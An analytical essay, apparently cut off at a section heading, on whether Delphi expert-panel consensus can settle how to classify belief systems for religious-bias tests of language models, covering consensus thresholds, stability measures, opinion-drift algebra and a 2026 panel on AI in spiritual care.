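# Expert consensus by the Delphi method as a way to classify belief systems for language-model fairness tests

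## The Delphi method, belief classifications and the argument that joins them

A fairness test for a language model measures whether the model treats groups of people differently. Most such tests change only the group named in a prompt and compare the responses. To test for religious bias, researchers first need a list of belief systems. These are the religions, denominations and secular outlooks that people hold or identify with, such as Sunni Islam or atheism. Researchers can ask a panel of experts and community members to agree on the list. A well-known procedure for this is the Delphi method, which surveys the panel in repeated rounds with anonymous answers. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed it early in the Cold War. Agreement reached this way may not settle how to classify beliefs.

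### One Christian group or three

A recent test shows how much depends on the list of groups. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user tell a model that they had belonged to one religion all their life, now felt drawn to another, and wanted the model's thoughts. A second model scored each reply from 1 (strongly discourages the move) to 7 (strongly encourages it). The team then swapped the two religions and compared the scores. The 14 groups form 14 × 13 = 182 ordered pairs, which makes 3,640 replies across 20 models.

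Three of the 14 groups are classified as Christian: Catholic, Evangelical Protestant and Mainline Protestant. Latter-day Saints and Jehovah's Witnesses are listed with Bahá'ís under "Minority religions". The team left out Eastern Orthodox Christians and Historically Black Protestants so that Christian denominations would not weigh too heavily in the comparisons. These choices are all defensible, but each could have been made differently. For example, "Minority religions" is based on size while "Christian" and "Dharmic" are based on tradition, so Latter-day Saints could also have gone under "Christian".

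If the team had treated "Christian" as one group, the test would have had 12 groups and 132 pairs, 50 fewer than it did. Six of the lost pairs are moves between Christian groups, such as Catholic to Evangelical, which the smaller test could not cover at all. All 20 models supported joining the Catholic faith more than leaving it, and all 20 did the reverse for Jehovah's Witnesses. No other group had a unanimous result. A single Christian row would therefore blend the Catholic result with two less uniform Protestant results. Including Jehovah's Witnesses in that row would also combine the two most uniform results, which run in opposite directions. However, nobody knows what a merged test would find, because a model's response to "Christian" may reflect some other picture of Christianity rather than the average of its responses to three denominations. Israelsen and colleagues do not go as far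 as calling these asymmetries bias, because religions differ in, for example, how open they are to converts.

Other tests have used a single Christian group. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts people into Buddhist, Christian, Hindu, Jewish, Muslim and unaffiliated. *With a Grain of SALT* (2024) reports consistent disadvantages for text associated with Christians and Hindus, with atheists the most favoured. This seems to be the opposite of the 2026 result, where Catholics ranked at the top and atheists near the bottom. The tasks and models differ, so the grouping may not explain the reversal. But a test with one Christian label cannot show whether the disadvantage fell on Catholics, evangelicals or all Christians.

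### What a belief classification contains

A belief classification lists belief systems and assigns each one to a broader grouping category. The technical term for this is an ontology. The main example so far comes from a Google paper, *Ontology of Belief Diversity* (Fischella, van Liemt and Zhang, 2024). The paper places belief systems such as Buddhism and atheism under three grouping categories, Perception, Introspection and Testimony, which are named after ways people justify their beliefs. The classification has one entry for Christianity and no separate entry for Catholicism.

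Anyone who classifies belief systems has to decide which ones to include, how finely to divide the large ones, which category each belongs to and what to call the categories. People can agree on some of these decisions but not others.

Fischella and colleagues describe several uses for belief classifications. Engineers compile lists of words for religious identity that a filter or test should recognise. They track coverage by splitting data by group and looking for groups where a system does worse. They run counterfactual tests, changing the word for the group to see whether the output changes. They also put each belief system into a template such as "{Belief} practitioners are", let the model finish the sentence, and score how positive the result is.

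In all of these tests, a belief system without an entry gets no prompt and no score, so nobody will notice how the model treats it. Splitting groups, however, adds comparisons. In a test that compares every ordered pair, going from 14 groups to 28 raises the number of pairs from 182 to 756. Grouping categories matter when researchers pool results, or when they save work by testing a few members of each category and assuming that the others would give similar results.

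### How a Delphi procedure runs

*Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) explains the method by following one question about the world's population in 2000 through four questionnaires.

A Delphi study begins with choosing a panel, the people whose judgments it collects. For the population question, Brown suggests specialists in sociology, demography and population growth, and admits that picking them is an intricate problem. Organisers could judge candidates by their standing among peers, years of experience, access to information or own view of their competence. In the current manual, *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023) say that organisers usually choose panelists deliberately rather than at random, and that expertise can include lived experience. A panel on belief systems could therefore include scholars of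 religion, clergy, lay members and atheists.

A facilitator, either one person or a team, writes the questions. Many studies open with a preliminary round in which panelists propose the issues, and the facilitator turns their proposals into closed questions. In the first questionnaire of Brown's example, each panelist estimates the population and rates how competent they feel to estimate it, from 1 to 4.

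Panelists answer privately and never learn who gave which answer. *Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) justifies this with studies of committees, which had found that the person who talks most tends to sway the group, and that success in swaying it did not correlate significantly with competence on the problem.

The facilitator then returns a summary. For a numerical question, this is the median and the interquartile range, the span that holds the middle half of the answers. In the second round, Brown's panelists see these figures, revise their estimates if they wish and give reasons. Those with low estimates point to birth control and rising prosperity, and those with high estimates point to medical advances and better farming. In the third round, panelists read a digest of the reasons and say which ones fail to convince them. In the fourth, they read the counter-arguments and give a final estimate.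 The median of the final estimates is the group's answer. In Dalkey's version, only panelists whose answers lie far from the median have to justify them, a small difference that may matter.

According to Khodyakov and colleagues, the facilitator can end a Delphi study after a set number of rounds, when answers have become stable, or when the panel has reached consensus. Careful researchers set a consensus rule beforehand, for instance that 75% of ratings must lie above a given point. Answers can be stable even when the panel is evenly split, because stability means only that they have stopped changing. Published studies typically run for two to seven rounds, mostly toward the lower end, and it is not rare for half the panelists or more to drop out before the end.

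A classification item can go through the same steps as the population question. For example, panelists might rate, from 1 to 9, the statement that Catholics and Protestants should be separate entries. The facilitator returns the spread of ratings with a summary of the reasons, the panelists rate again, and the median rises from 5 to 8. In Brown's example, the median estimates a number that doesn't depend on the panel and that censuses would one day supply. Here, the median of 8 measures how strongly the panelists favour a split, and it is much less clear what it could estimate beyond their own opinion.

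### A method built for forecasts

That gap goes back to the method's origin. RAND researchers created Delphi in the late 1940s and early 1950s, during a project for the US Air Force, to improve social and technological forecasts. Dayé (2020), in *Experts, Social Scientists, and Techniques of Prognosis in Cold War America*, traces it to RAND's Mathematics Division, whose members asked experts when particular events would happen and expected the estimates to converge on a range that could be called expert consensus. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, published the early experiment, on how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output. They described the method's purpose as obtaining the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group.

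The method has since spread beyond forecasting. Medicine became its largest user from the 1980s on, and facilitators now also use it to consult patients and others with a stake in a decision. Khodyakov and colleagues recommend it for uses that include mapping agreement and disagreement on complex issues with no right or wrong answer, so a Delphi study of belief systems would not be a misuse.

The evidence that the Delphi method works carries over less easily to classifying beliefs. Dalkey reported that on questions with checkable answers, such as figures from an almanac, the median answer moved toward the truth more often than not. Where nobody could check the answers, he wrote, one could say only that opinions converge. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, also published by RAND, judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Even if that judgment is too harsh,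 a good record on almanac questions gives little support to a panel's view on how many groups to divide Christians into.

### Five assumptions

A Delphi panel brings together people who know the traditions or live in them. They answer anonymously, then reconsider in light of one another's reasons. The argument for using such a panel is roughly that once its members agree, the classification is settled and testers can use it. Fischella and colleagues come close to this position. They revised their classification with community feedback until they reached what they call "mutual agreement", although they never mention Delphi in their paper and their process only partly resembled it. The panel's agreement settles the classification only if five conditions hold.

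1. Panelists move because of reasons. If a panelist who wanted one Christian group comes round to three, an argument in the summary should have persuaded her. Dalkey saw social pressure at work in convergence alongside rethinking and new information, and could not yet say how much each contributed. Khodyakov and colleagues also warn of forced consensus, in which dissenters change their answers just to get the study over with.

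2. There is an answer to find, or a convention the panel is entitled to set. Either would do, but they need different support. For an answer, there must be some fact about whether Catholics and Protestants form one group or several. For a convention, there must be some reason why this panel's choice should bind the people who build the tests and the communities the tests describe.

3. Agreements on single items fit together into one classification. Panelists usually rate items one at a time. They could agree that the list should stay short and then agree, item by item, to add every denomination that anyone proposed.

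4. Another suitable panel would end in the same place. Critics have long faulted Delphi for low replicability and for results that depend on who the panelists are, and Khodyakov and colleagues count both among its limitations. If a second panel with equally good credentials would divide Christians differently, the result owes as much to the guest list as to the subject.

5. The agreed categories are the right ones for detecting bias. A grouping can be sound theology, and acceptable to everyone in it, and still be a poor instrument. A panel might have excellent grounds for placing Catholics and Jehovah's Witnesses together under Christianity. Testers who then reported one Christian score would miss the sharpest contrast that Israelsen and colleagues found.

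### Three senses of "settle"

The harm from a false assumption depends on what the panel's agreement is meant to achieve, and "settle" can mean at least three things.

Reaching consensus can mean finding a truth. Brown's population question has a true answer, and since 2000 anyone has been able to compare the panel's median with the count. If there is also a truth about how belief systems divide, a panel's agreement is evidence for it, but even a unanimous panel can be wrong. This sense of consensus is the most demanding. It requires panelists who respond to reasons, and disagreement between two good panels would seriously undermine it, since they cannot both be right about the same fact.

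It can also mean fixing a working convention. Scotland's Census offers three Christian boxes (Church of Scotland, Roman Catholic and Other Christian), while the census form for England and Wales offers one. The draft detailed list for England and Wales, in UK Data Service's *Religion in the 2021/22 Census*, has 57 codes, including separate ones for Druid, Heathen, Pagan and Wicca, but only one for Christian. The two census offices can differ without either being factually wrong about Christianity, because each needed categories for its own purposes. In Scotland those purposes include equality monitoring, which is quite close to fairness testing. A convention can be clumsy, or unfair to the people it groups together, but it is not false. If a second panel prefers different categories, results become harder to compare, but the first panel's choice is not refuted. It matters more whether the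 categories suit their purpose and whether the panel had any standing to choose them.

It can also mean ending a dispute, so that people who objected to a classification stop objecting. This can happen without either of the others. Tired panelists may accept a compromise that none of them thinks is correct and that no tester finds useful. Conversely, a census office fixes a convention when it prints the form, but people who dislike being classified as "Other Christian" may go on disliking it for decades.

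Delphi is not especially well suited to ending disputes. Its panels are small and do not represent a wider population, so most members of any tradition will have had no say. Anonymity protects panelists from pressure, but if it extends to the published report, a community cannot tell who spoke for it. The panelists themselves may still disagree at the end. Dalkey considered a spread of opinion in the last round normal and did not particularly try for unanimity, because demanding it would bring back the pressure to conform that the method was meant to reduce. A facilitator can therefore report a group answer on whether Christians are one group or three while a substantial part of the panel still rejects it.

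## When a panel counts as agreed, and why panelists change their answers

Suppose 20 panelists rate the statement that Catholics and Protestants should be separate entries, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Three choose 1, two choose 2, twelve choose 3 and three choose 4, so 15 of the 20 (75%) agree. If consensus requires 70% agreement, the facilitator reports that the panel wants separate entries, but if it requires 80%, the facilitator reports no consensus from the same ratings.

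Delphi studies have no standard threshold for agreement. *Prioritization of public health financing, organization, and workforce transformation*, a Canadian Delphi study, lists 70%, 75% and 80% as thresholds in use, and *Towards a definition of refractory neuropathic pain for epidemiological research* mentions that some authors accept 51%. The Canadian researchers chose 70% because their panelists came from different organisations whose goals might not align. That is understandable, but it lowers the threshold where disagreement is most likely, and the same reasoning would apply at least as well to a panel of clergy, scholars and atheists.

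A percentage also treats mild and strong answers alike, so many facilitators add the median and the interquartile range. In the example, the median is 3 and the interquartile range is below 1, so the item passes a rule that requires a median of at least 3 and a range of at most 1. These measures do little to expose strong dissent, because the interquartile range leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the answers and the three panelists who chose 1 make up only 15%. None of these statistics would change if those three were the only Catholics on the panel.

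A narrow range of answers also does not show that panelists agree with the statement. The German-language study *Big Data in health promotion and prevention* used an interquartile range of at most 1 as its rule for five-point scales, so a panel with half its answers at the neutral 3 and half at 4 would pass. Rules based on the standard deviation can be even looser. *Prioritizing barriers and strategies for non-toxic material adoption in interior design* accepts a standard deviation of up to 1.64 on a five-point scale. If twenty panelists were spread evenly, four on each point, their answers would have a standard deviation of about 1.4, which this rule, taken alone, would count as acceptable agreement.

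When panelists rank items instead of rating them, facilitators often measure agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no common order) to 1 (identical rankings). If m panelists rank n items, the facilitator adds up the ranks each item received and computes S, the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Then W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

Suppose three panelists rank which Christian groups most need their own entry. All three put Catholics first, two put Protestants second and Orthodox Christians third, and the other reverses those two. The rank totals are 3, 7 and 8, their average is 6, and the squared differences from that average add up to S = 9 + 1 + 4 = 14. W is then 168/216, or about 0.78. That is high, but W measures only how much the panelists agree on the order. They could have a W of 1 even if one wanted three Christian entries and another wanted only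 "Christian".

*How to reach agreement* reanalysed two Delphi projects that chose which outcomes to measure in newborn medicine. Ranking the outcomes by mean, median or share of high ratings gave similar orders, but different consensus rules produced very different final lists. A belief classification would face the same problem, since two facilitators could agree on which groups the panel favours most and still publish lists of different lengths. Fixing the rule in advance stops a facilitator from choosing the list after seeing the ratings, but it doesn't establish whether 70% or 80% is the better threshold.

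### Stable answers and agreed answers

If a panel is split ten to ten and no panelist changes their answer between rounds, the answers are stable but the panel has not agreed. Facilitators therefore need a measure of stability as well as a rule for consensus.

In a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's handbook *The Delphi Method* (1975), Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer worked out a simple way to measure stability. They counted how many panelists chose each rating in two successive rounds and added up the sizes of the differences. A panelist who moves from 6 to 7 changes two of the counts, so they halved the total, then divided it by the number of panelists. For one item, with 21 panelists, the differences between the first two rounds came to 12, which is 6 net moves, or about 29%. Between the next two rounds they came to 4, which is 2 net moves, or just under 10%.

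They called an item stable if its ratings changed by less than 15% between rounds. They took that figure from their own data and treated it as background noise, because even panelists who had already chosen the most popular rating changed their answers at about that rate. They preferred stability to consensus as a signal to stop because it lets a facilitator end the study while the panel is still clearly split.

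The measure does not detect changes that cancel out. If one panelist moves from 2 to 4 while another moves from 4 to 2, the counts stay the same and the item looks stable, although both panelists have reversed their positions.

Holey, Feeley and colleagues (2007), in *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, measured agreement separately from stability in a three-round study with 12 participants. They tracked agreement through percentages and the spread of ratings. For stability, they compared importance rankings between rounds using kappa, a measure of how well two sets of answers match. Other researchers treat stability as evidence of agreement. In *Global health governance performance during Covid-19, what needs to be changed?*, all but one of the panelists kept their scores after the second round, and the researchers took this as a sign of consensus. But unchanged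 scores don't show agreement, because a panel split ten to ten could also keep its scores.

It is also a mistake to stop a Delphi study while panelists are still changing their answers. *The Delphi Technique* (1986), an experiment with six rounds, found that groups' answers became stable after the fourth. Many published studies stop after two or three, so their final percentages may come from panels whose answers were still changing.

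### What draws the answers together

Answers in a Delphi procedure usually converge. In Dalkey and Helmer's experiment, seven experts answered five questionnaires about atomic bombs. Their first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, but by the end the highest was about twice the lowest. Dalkey (1968) reported the same pattern across a series of experiments in *Experiments in Group Prediction*. In most cases, the answers started far apart and moved closer together round by round.

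Whether a panel's agreement can settle a classification depends more on why the panelists converged than on how much they did. The first assumption was that panelists change their answers because reasons persuade them. Dalkey and Helmer had no comparison group that saw only the other experts' numbers, so their results could reflect either persuasion or imitation.

If panelists merely copied one another, their final answer might be no more accurate than the average of their first answers, so accuracy is an indirect test for copying. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed the experiments and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than such averages in twelve studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five, less accurate in one and tied in two. This is a good record, but Rowe and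 Wright warned that laboratory versions differ a lot from the original method. For example, many participants were not experts, as in *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969), where the experiments relied on UCLA students.

More direct evidence comes from an experiment that varied what participants received between rounds. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, had two groups answer 20 general-information questions and then revise their answers. Replacing the median and quartiles with more detailed statistics about the group's answers did not improve accuracy. Adding a relevant fact to the median and quartiles improved accuracy by a statistically significant margin, and participants also changed more of their answers. So Delphi participants do respond to information, and it makes them more accurate on questions with a checkable answer.

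Panelists also respond to numbers alone, including false ones. Scheibe and colleagues asked 21 members of a transport-planning class to rate the importance of nine goals for a hypothetical road link on a nine-point scale. After the first rating round, they falsified the feedback for the goal of keeping construction and operating costs low. The class had largely agreed about this goal, but the false chart showed a mean far from the real one. The chart came without written comments, so the participants had no argument to weigh, yet a number of them moved toward the false mean in the next round.

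In the third round, after seeing the real second-round ratings, most of the class returned to roughly their original answers, but the ratings stayed slightly shifted to the end. The false chart therefore influenced people's answers without replacing their judgment. The test was small, with one falsified goal and no control group. The class also completed its first three rating rounds in a single two-hour session, which left little time to write out reasons, whereas real panels usually have weeks.

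Tolon (2005), in *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, asked panelists with a background in mathematics to estimate the areas of irregular shapes, then gave them a false group answer. Most moved toward it, and the effect grew with repetition. Their confidence in their answers also mostly rose over the rounds. This is stronger evidence against the first assumption than the classroom result, because these panelists could have relied on their own measurements. The area of a shape is also a matter of fact. Someone who is unsure whether Jehovah's Witnesses belong under "Christian" has nothing comparable to measure, and may rely on the group even more.

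In 1974, Sackman described Delphi's convergence as manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus. Helmer, one of the method's inventors, replied that the critique rested almost entirely on misconception. The false-feedback experiments partly support Sackman's charge, since they show that suggestion alone can change panelists' answers. They do not show that suggestion explains most of the change when feedback is accurate, and the experiment with added facts is evidence that it does not explain all of it.

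Asking only outliers to justify their answers also puts more pressure on them than on other panelists. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, counted answers outside the interquartile range as outliers. A panelist with a minority view on the list of Christian groups therefore has to write an explanation in every round or move toward the middle, which is less work.

In another chapter of Linstone and Turoff's handbook, Mulgrave and Ducanis compared the students who scored highest and lowest on a test of dogmatism. In the second round, between 51% and 76% of those outside the interquartile range changed their answers, depending on the group and the type of question, compared with at most 30% of those inside it. On questions about what people's values should be, which an almanac can't answer, those outside the range changed their answers in 59% of cases in one group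 and 72% in the other. The rates for questions an almanac could answer were similar (63% and 76%). Some of these students may have found good arguments in the feedback, but the similar rates suggest that being in the minority is itself a large part of why people reconsider, whether or not the question has a factual answer.

### Whether the right people move

Defenders of Delphi can accept most of this, but they reply that the panelists who change their answers are mainly the ones who know least. A panelist who guessed the population of Peru has good reason to shift toward the median, while one who has just read the census keeps the same answer. The group's answer then improves even if nobody reads an argument, because the uninformed panelists' answers get closer to those of the informed.

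The evidence on accuracy fits this account, but the direct evidence is thinner. Dalkey and colleagues found that on almanac questions, answers from people who called themselves highly confident could give a better group estimate, provided there were enough such people. Confidence is therefore some guide to accuracy, but this doesn't show that less confident people change their answers more. Scheibe and colleagues tested that idea with questionnaires before and after their study, and called the evidence "somewhat sketchy". The share of answers a participant marked as highly confident was not significantly related to how much they changed their answers. Feeling in tune with the rest of the class had a significant positive correlation with the amount of change in the second round.

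*Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people made forecasts, saw a group's opinions and then revised their forecasts. The experiment varied the size of the group and the diversity of its opinions. Group size affected how likely people were to change their forecasts, in a U-shaped pattern, but not how much the forecasts improved. Evidently, the factors that lead panelists to change their answers do not always improve those answers.

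Scheibe and colleagues also noticed that the participants who conformed most were among the least satisfied with the results. They suspected that anonymity, which is supposed to protect dissenters, may have let people "capitulate, but only on paper". A panelist who does this still holds the original view and may say so after the classification is published.

### A panel that only averages

A little algebra shows how much can happen without any reasons. DeGroot (1974), in *Reaching a Consensus*, described people who repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's opinions. In a simple version for a Delphi panel, each panelist starts with a rating x. After each round the facilitator returns the group mean m, and each panelist moves a fixed fraction a of the way toward it:

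new x = x + a(m − x)

A panelist with a = 0.5 closes half the gap each time, and one with a = 0.1 closes a tenth of it. Panelists change their answers this way without hearing an argument or learning a fact.

To find where the ratings end up, divide each panelist's rating by that panelist's own a, and add up the results. In one round a rating changes by a(m − x), so x/a changes by m − x. Over the whole panel these changes cancel out, because differences from a mean always add up to zero. The sum of x/a therefore stays the same in every round. Once all the panelists have arrived at a common rating c, that sum equals c times the sum of 1/a. It follows that

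c = (sum of x/a) ÷ (sum of 1/a)

The final rating is a weighted average of the starting ratings, and each panelist's weight is 1/a. The panelists who move least count most.

Suppose three panelists rate the case for separate Christian entries at 2, 4 and 9 on a nine-point scale, so their mean is 5. In each revision, a panelist moves a fraction *a* of the way to the current mean. The first two have *a* = 0.5 and the third has *a* = 0.1. After two revisions their ratings are about 4.2, 4.9 and 8.3. If they continue, they converge on (4 + 8 + 90) ÷ (2 + 2 + 10) = 102/14, or about 7.3, with the third panelist's first rating carrying 71% of the weight. A facilitator looking only at the last round would see unanimous support for splitting Christians, although two of the three panelists started at 4 or below.

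The defence that the uninformed move more can be made exact here. Suppose the ratings estimate a real quantity and each panelist's error is independent of the others'. The most accurate weighted average then weights each panelist by one divided by the variance of their errors. A panel arrives at those weights if each person's a is proportional to that variance, so that someone whose errors have five times the variance moves five times as readily. Stubbornness in the more accurate panelists would then improve the group's answer. But a panelist can also be stubborn because of temperament or loyalty. A church official who will never accept a shared entry with a rival church has a very small a, and so gets a very large weight, whatever they know about fairness tests.

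The result also depends on which summary statistic the facilitator gives the panel. Scheibe and colleagues gave their class the mean, while Dalkey's version uses the median. If the same three panelists see the median, which is 4, the one who gave that answer has no reason to move. The other two move towards it from either side, so the panel converges on 4 instead of 7.3. These two results fall on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint, so the choice of statistic would decide whether the panel favours a split.

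Real panelists are less mechanical than this, and on a four-point scale they cannot move by a tenth of a point. The median version is still a useful check, because the median never changes if panelists only drift toward it without crossing it. Drift alone therefore makes it hard to explain Dalkey's finding that medians on almanac questions moved toward the truth more often than not. When agreement rises but the median stays the same, drift is enough to explain the rise.

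### A panel on AI in spiritual care

Winiger, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Spiritual Care*, asked a panel of experts what AI should and should not do in the work of hospital chaplains and others who give spiritual care. Of the 149 people they invited, 102 completed the first round and 83 the second.

| Panelists | Round 1 | Round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 102 | 83 |
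| **Religious identification** | | |
| Mainline Protestant | 42 | 35 |
| Catholic | 12 | 7 |
| Evangelical | 7 | 7 |
| Other Christian | 5 | 4 |
| Humanist | 5 | 2 |
| Jewish | 4 | 4 |
| Buddhist | 3 | 3 |
| Muslim | 3 | 3 |
| Spiritual but not religious | 1 | 1 |
| No religious identification | 1 | 1 |
| Not reported | 19 | 16 |
| **Profession** | | |
| Spiritual care and chaplaincy | 61 | 51 |
| Theology and religious studies | 20 | 16 |
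| Other | 21 | 16 |
| **Location** | | |
| North America | 67 | 54 |
| Europe | 32 | 26 |
| Asia or Oceania | 3 | 3 |

Of the 67 second-round panelists who gave a religious identification, 53 were Christian. Winiger and colleagues found no reliable differences in ratings between religious groups, but they concede that they had too few non-Christians to rule them out. With only three Muslims and three Buddhists, they could have detected only a very large difference. Experiments that vary who sits on a panel are a better way to find out how much its composition matters. Three members of the research team also served as panelists.

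The first round had 10 rated questions and 14 open ones, which drew 2,668 comments. The team coded the comments into themes and turned the themes into new items for a second questionnaire, which had 213 items. Before answering it, panelists saw their own earlier ratings, summary statistics for the whole panel and a selection of comments. They could then change their ratings on the original 10 questions.

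The consensus rule for these ratings combined several of the measures above. On a scale from 1 to 4, "strong agreement" required a median of 3 or 4, an interquartile range of at most 1, and at least 80% of panelists agreeing. "Moderate agreement" required the same median and interquartile range, but only 60% to 79% of panelists agreeing. The 20 ratings about Catholics and Protestants, which passed a 70% rule but failed an 80% one, would count here as moderate agreement.

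"Do not know" answers did not count toward the percentages. The effect is clearest in the question of whether the benefits of AI in spiritual care outweigh the risks. In the first round, 57 of the 76 panelists with a countable answer agreed (75%), which counts as moderate agreement. In the second-round results, where panelists could also choose "about equal" or "do not know or it depends", only 38 of 83 (46%) chose "the benefits outweigh the risks". But those 38 were 76% of the 50 who picked one side or the other, almost the same share as before, so the panel had probably not turned against AI. The first round's four-point scale had no middle option for people who thought the benefits and risks were about equal. Apparent agreement on whether Latter-day Saints are Christian could easily disappear in the same way once panelists can answer "it depends".

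Panelists' answers changed most between rounds on whether AI might in future take over some spiritual-care tasks entirely. In the first round, 48 of 89 panelists (53.9%) agreed, too few for consensus. In the second, 80% agreed, just enough for strong agreement. Of the panelists who answered in both rounds, 52.2% changed their rating. The statistical test compared the same people's answers in both rounds, so dropouts do not explain the shift.

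The median for this item was 3 both times, so drift toward the middle of the panel could have produced the whole rise. It seems at least as likely that panelists were influenced by a list of specific tasks they worked through between the two ratings. The list included scheduling patients and writing reports, and 94.9% agreed that AI could take over such administrative work in future. Someone who has just agreed to that can hardly deny that AI might take over "some" tasks. Panelists would then have had a reason to change their answers, though more because the question had become clearer than because they saw chaplaincy differently.

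A second item helps to separate the two explanations. On whether AI can take over some tasks today, panelists split 46 to 46 in the first round, with a median of 2.5. Drift toward that median would not have favored either side, yet answers still moved significantly toward accepting AI. Something besides the pull of the group probably influenced the panelists, such as the task list, the comments or several more months of using AI. Without a comparison group that saw only the statistics, nobody can say how much each contributed.

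The study stopped after this round because seven of the 10 repeated items were stable, which exactly met the 70% minimum set in advance. The item that had just moved from no consensus to strong agreement was one of the three unstable ones, so its 80% figure had not settled. A third round might have moved it higher, or back down, as happened with the transport class.

Even the items called "stable" were not fully settled. On average, 38.7% of panelists changed their rating of an item between rounds. Winiger and colleagues called an item stable if a statistical test detected no overall shift up or down, but changes in opposite directions can cancel out in such a test. The test is also less likely to detect a shift when there are fewer panelists, so a small panel would meet this standard sooner than a large one whose members changed their ratings in the same way.

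### Agreement without shared reasons

The panel agreed much more readily on what AI must not do than on why. It reached strong agreement on 75% of the items about limits on AI, but on only 42% of the theological and ethical items. For example, 86.8% of panelists agreed that AI must not perform sacraments or lead rituals, which met the rule for strong agreement. The statement that rituals and sacraments performed by AI are invalid or inappropriate did not meet the rule, with 70.8% agreement and an interquartile range of 2. Almost all panelists (96.3%) agreed to a limit on AI's role in moral decisions, but only 40.8% agreed that such decisions should rest with religious authorities.

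The contrast is real but less sharp than it looks from these pairs. The statement about invalid rituals would have passed under a plain 70% rule, but it was excluded because its ratings were too widely spread. Some theological objections reached strong agreement, including the objection that replacing embodied human presence with AI undermines the sacred dimension of care (86.3%). Rejecting the authority of religious leaders over moral decisions also does not show that panelists were confused about the limit, since they could have had other reasons, such as the patient's right to decide.

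Winiger and colleagues explain the pattern with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing, or remaining unsure, about the principles behind it. Judges do this when they support the same verdict for different reasons and write a narrow opinion that avoids the deeper question. Sunstein thinks this is often sensible, because the case needs a decision and the abstract questions may be too large to resolve. Chaplains already work this way, according to Winiger and colleagues. They share a professional commitment not to proselytise, although their traditions have very different views of conversion. Winiger and colleagues also acknowledge that such a consensus could be superficial and may not last.

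In *Relating to AI in Spiritual Care*, a commentary on the study, Warmenhoven, Aartsen and Notermans (2026) discuss the panel's top-ranked risk, the loss of human connection. They draw on the philosopher Martin Buber's distinction between meeting another being as a "thou" and treating it as an "it". This distinction could be a reason to keep spiritual care human, since an AI has no mortality or existential crises of its own. But Buber thought a person could have an I-thou relationship even with a tree, and they end by asking whether one with an AI is possible. A chaplain could accept the panel's limits and answer that question either way.

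In a belief classification, this kind of agreement can satisfy the first assumption, which requires panelists to change their answers for reasons but not for the same reasons. A theologian might want separate entries for Catholics and Protestants because the two differ over church authority, a sociologist because the groups have different histories of discrimination, and an engineer because models respond to the two names differently. All three can sincerely rate the split at 4.

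Panelists who agreed on one item may still disagree on the next. If the facilitator asks whether Anglicans need their own entry, the theologian may say yes, the sociologist may say it depends on the country, and the engineer will want to run the prompts first. Their earlier agreement gives them no common principle to apply, so the facilitator has to ask the panel about each new group separately.

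## The Google belief classification and how it was reached

Fischella and colleagues looked for a principle for grouping belief systems, so that reviewers who agreed on it could place a new one without starting again. The classification also had to be short enough for people to read and engineers to use, and had to give everyone "a sense of belonging". The team hoped everyone would adopt it, in society at large as well as in machine learning. They took their drafts to an internal committee at Google and to user groups from several traditions, and rewrote the drafts when people objected.

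### From counting gods to sources of knowledge

The first draft was a tree with several levels that separated secular from organised religions and sorted some belief systems by their number of gods. The committee asked for simpler and more authoritative distinctions. Counting gods works badly for Buddhism and Hinduism, because each includes forms that worship many deities and forms that worship none. Some reviewers wanted to sort belief systems by their followers' goals.

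Fischella and colleagues drew two rules from this round. The first was to group belief systems by the principles that lead people to believe, rather than by what they believe. The second was to avoid attributes that only correlate with a belief, such as geography, race or historical origin. A category called "Indian religions" would break the second rule, because most Hindus live in India but living there is not part of being a Hindu. The team criticised an older East/West classification for the same reason.

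Version 2.0 had four categories: Rationalism, Empiricism, Dharma and Religion. Hindus and Buddhists share the term "dharma", which roughly means a teaching or a moral order, and the team wanted this version to represent both traditions better than the first draft had. Reviewers liked the idea of sorting by how people justify their beliefs, but many disliked the labels, including "Religion" for Christianity and "Dharma" for Buddhism. Putting Christianity under "Religion" and Buddhism elsewhere implies that Buddhism is not a religion. The team conceded that they had chosen the labels rather arbitrarily and had no clear reason for having four. However, Israelsen and colleagues used a similar label in 2026, putting Hindus, Buddhists and Sikhs under "Dharmic".

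At this point the team also considered replacing the tree with a plain list. They kept a hierarchy because it lets people whose belief system has no entry find a category that includes them. They were especially wary of lists ranked by number of followers, which they thought imply that some religions are superior, and cited a ranked list on Wikipedia that left out Judaism. To keep the hierarchy simple, they used a single layer of categories above the belief systems.

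Version 2.1 had three categories (human reason, perception and testimony), with subcategories for groups that needed them. Most user groups found the term "perception" non-substantive. Version 2.2 changed the wording and moved some Hindu-leaning terms. The Hindu user group considered this an improvement, but some Buddhists found it unfamiliar or confusing. Version 2.3 was meant to clear up the confusion. The team added "Dharma" to a category by then called Discernment, although reviewers of version 2.0 had objected to "Dharma" as a label for Buddhism.

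The revisions continued through version 2.4, and the final categories are Perception, Introspection and Testimony. The names come from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justification. Philosophers commonly list these three as sources of knowledge, along with reason and memory.

So "perception" came back after most user groups had found that it meant little. They may have changed their minds, since seeing it beside "introspection" makes it clearer that "perception" refers to the outer senses. They may also have deferred to a standard list from philosophy, or not objected again. Ratings of each label in each version would have helped to separate these possibilities, but the team reports none. The origin of the final labels also weakens the claim that the community arrived at them. Reviewers' objections eliminated several alternatives, but the replacements came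 from a textbook list that predated the project.

### Why sources of knowledge, and how well they fit

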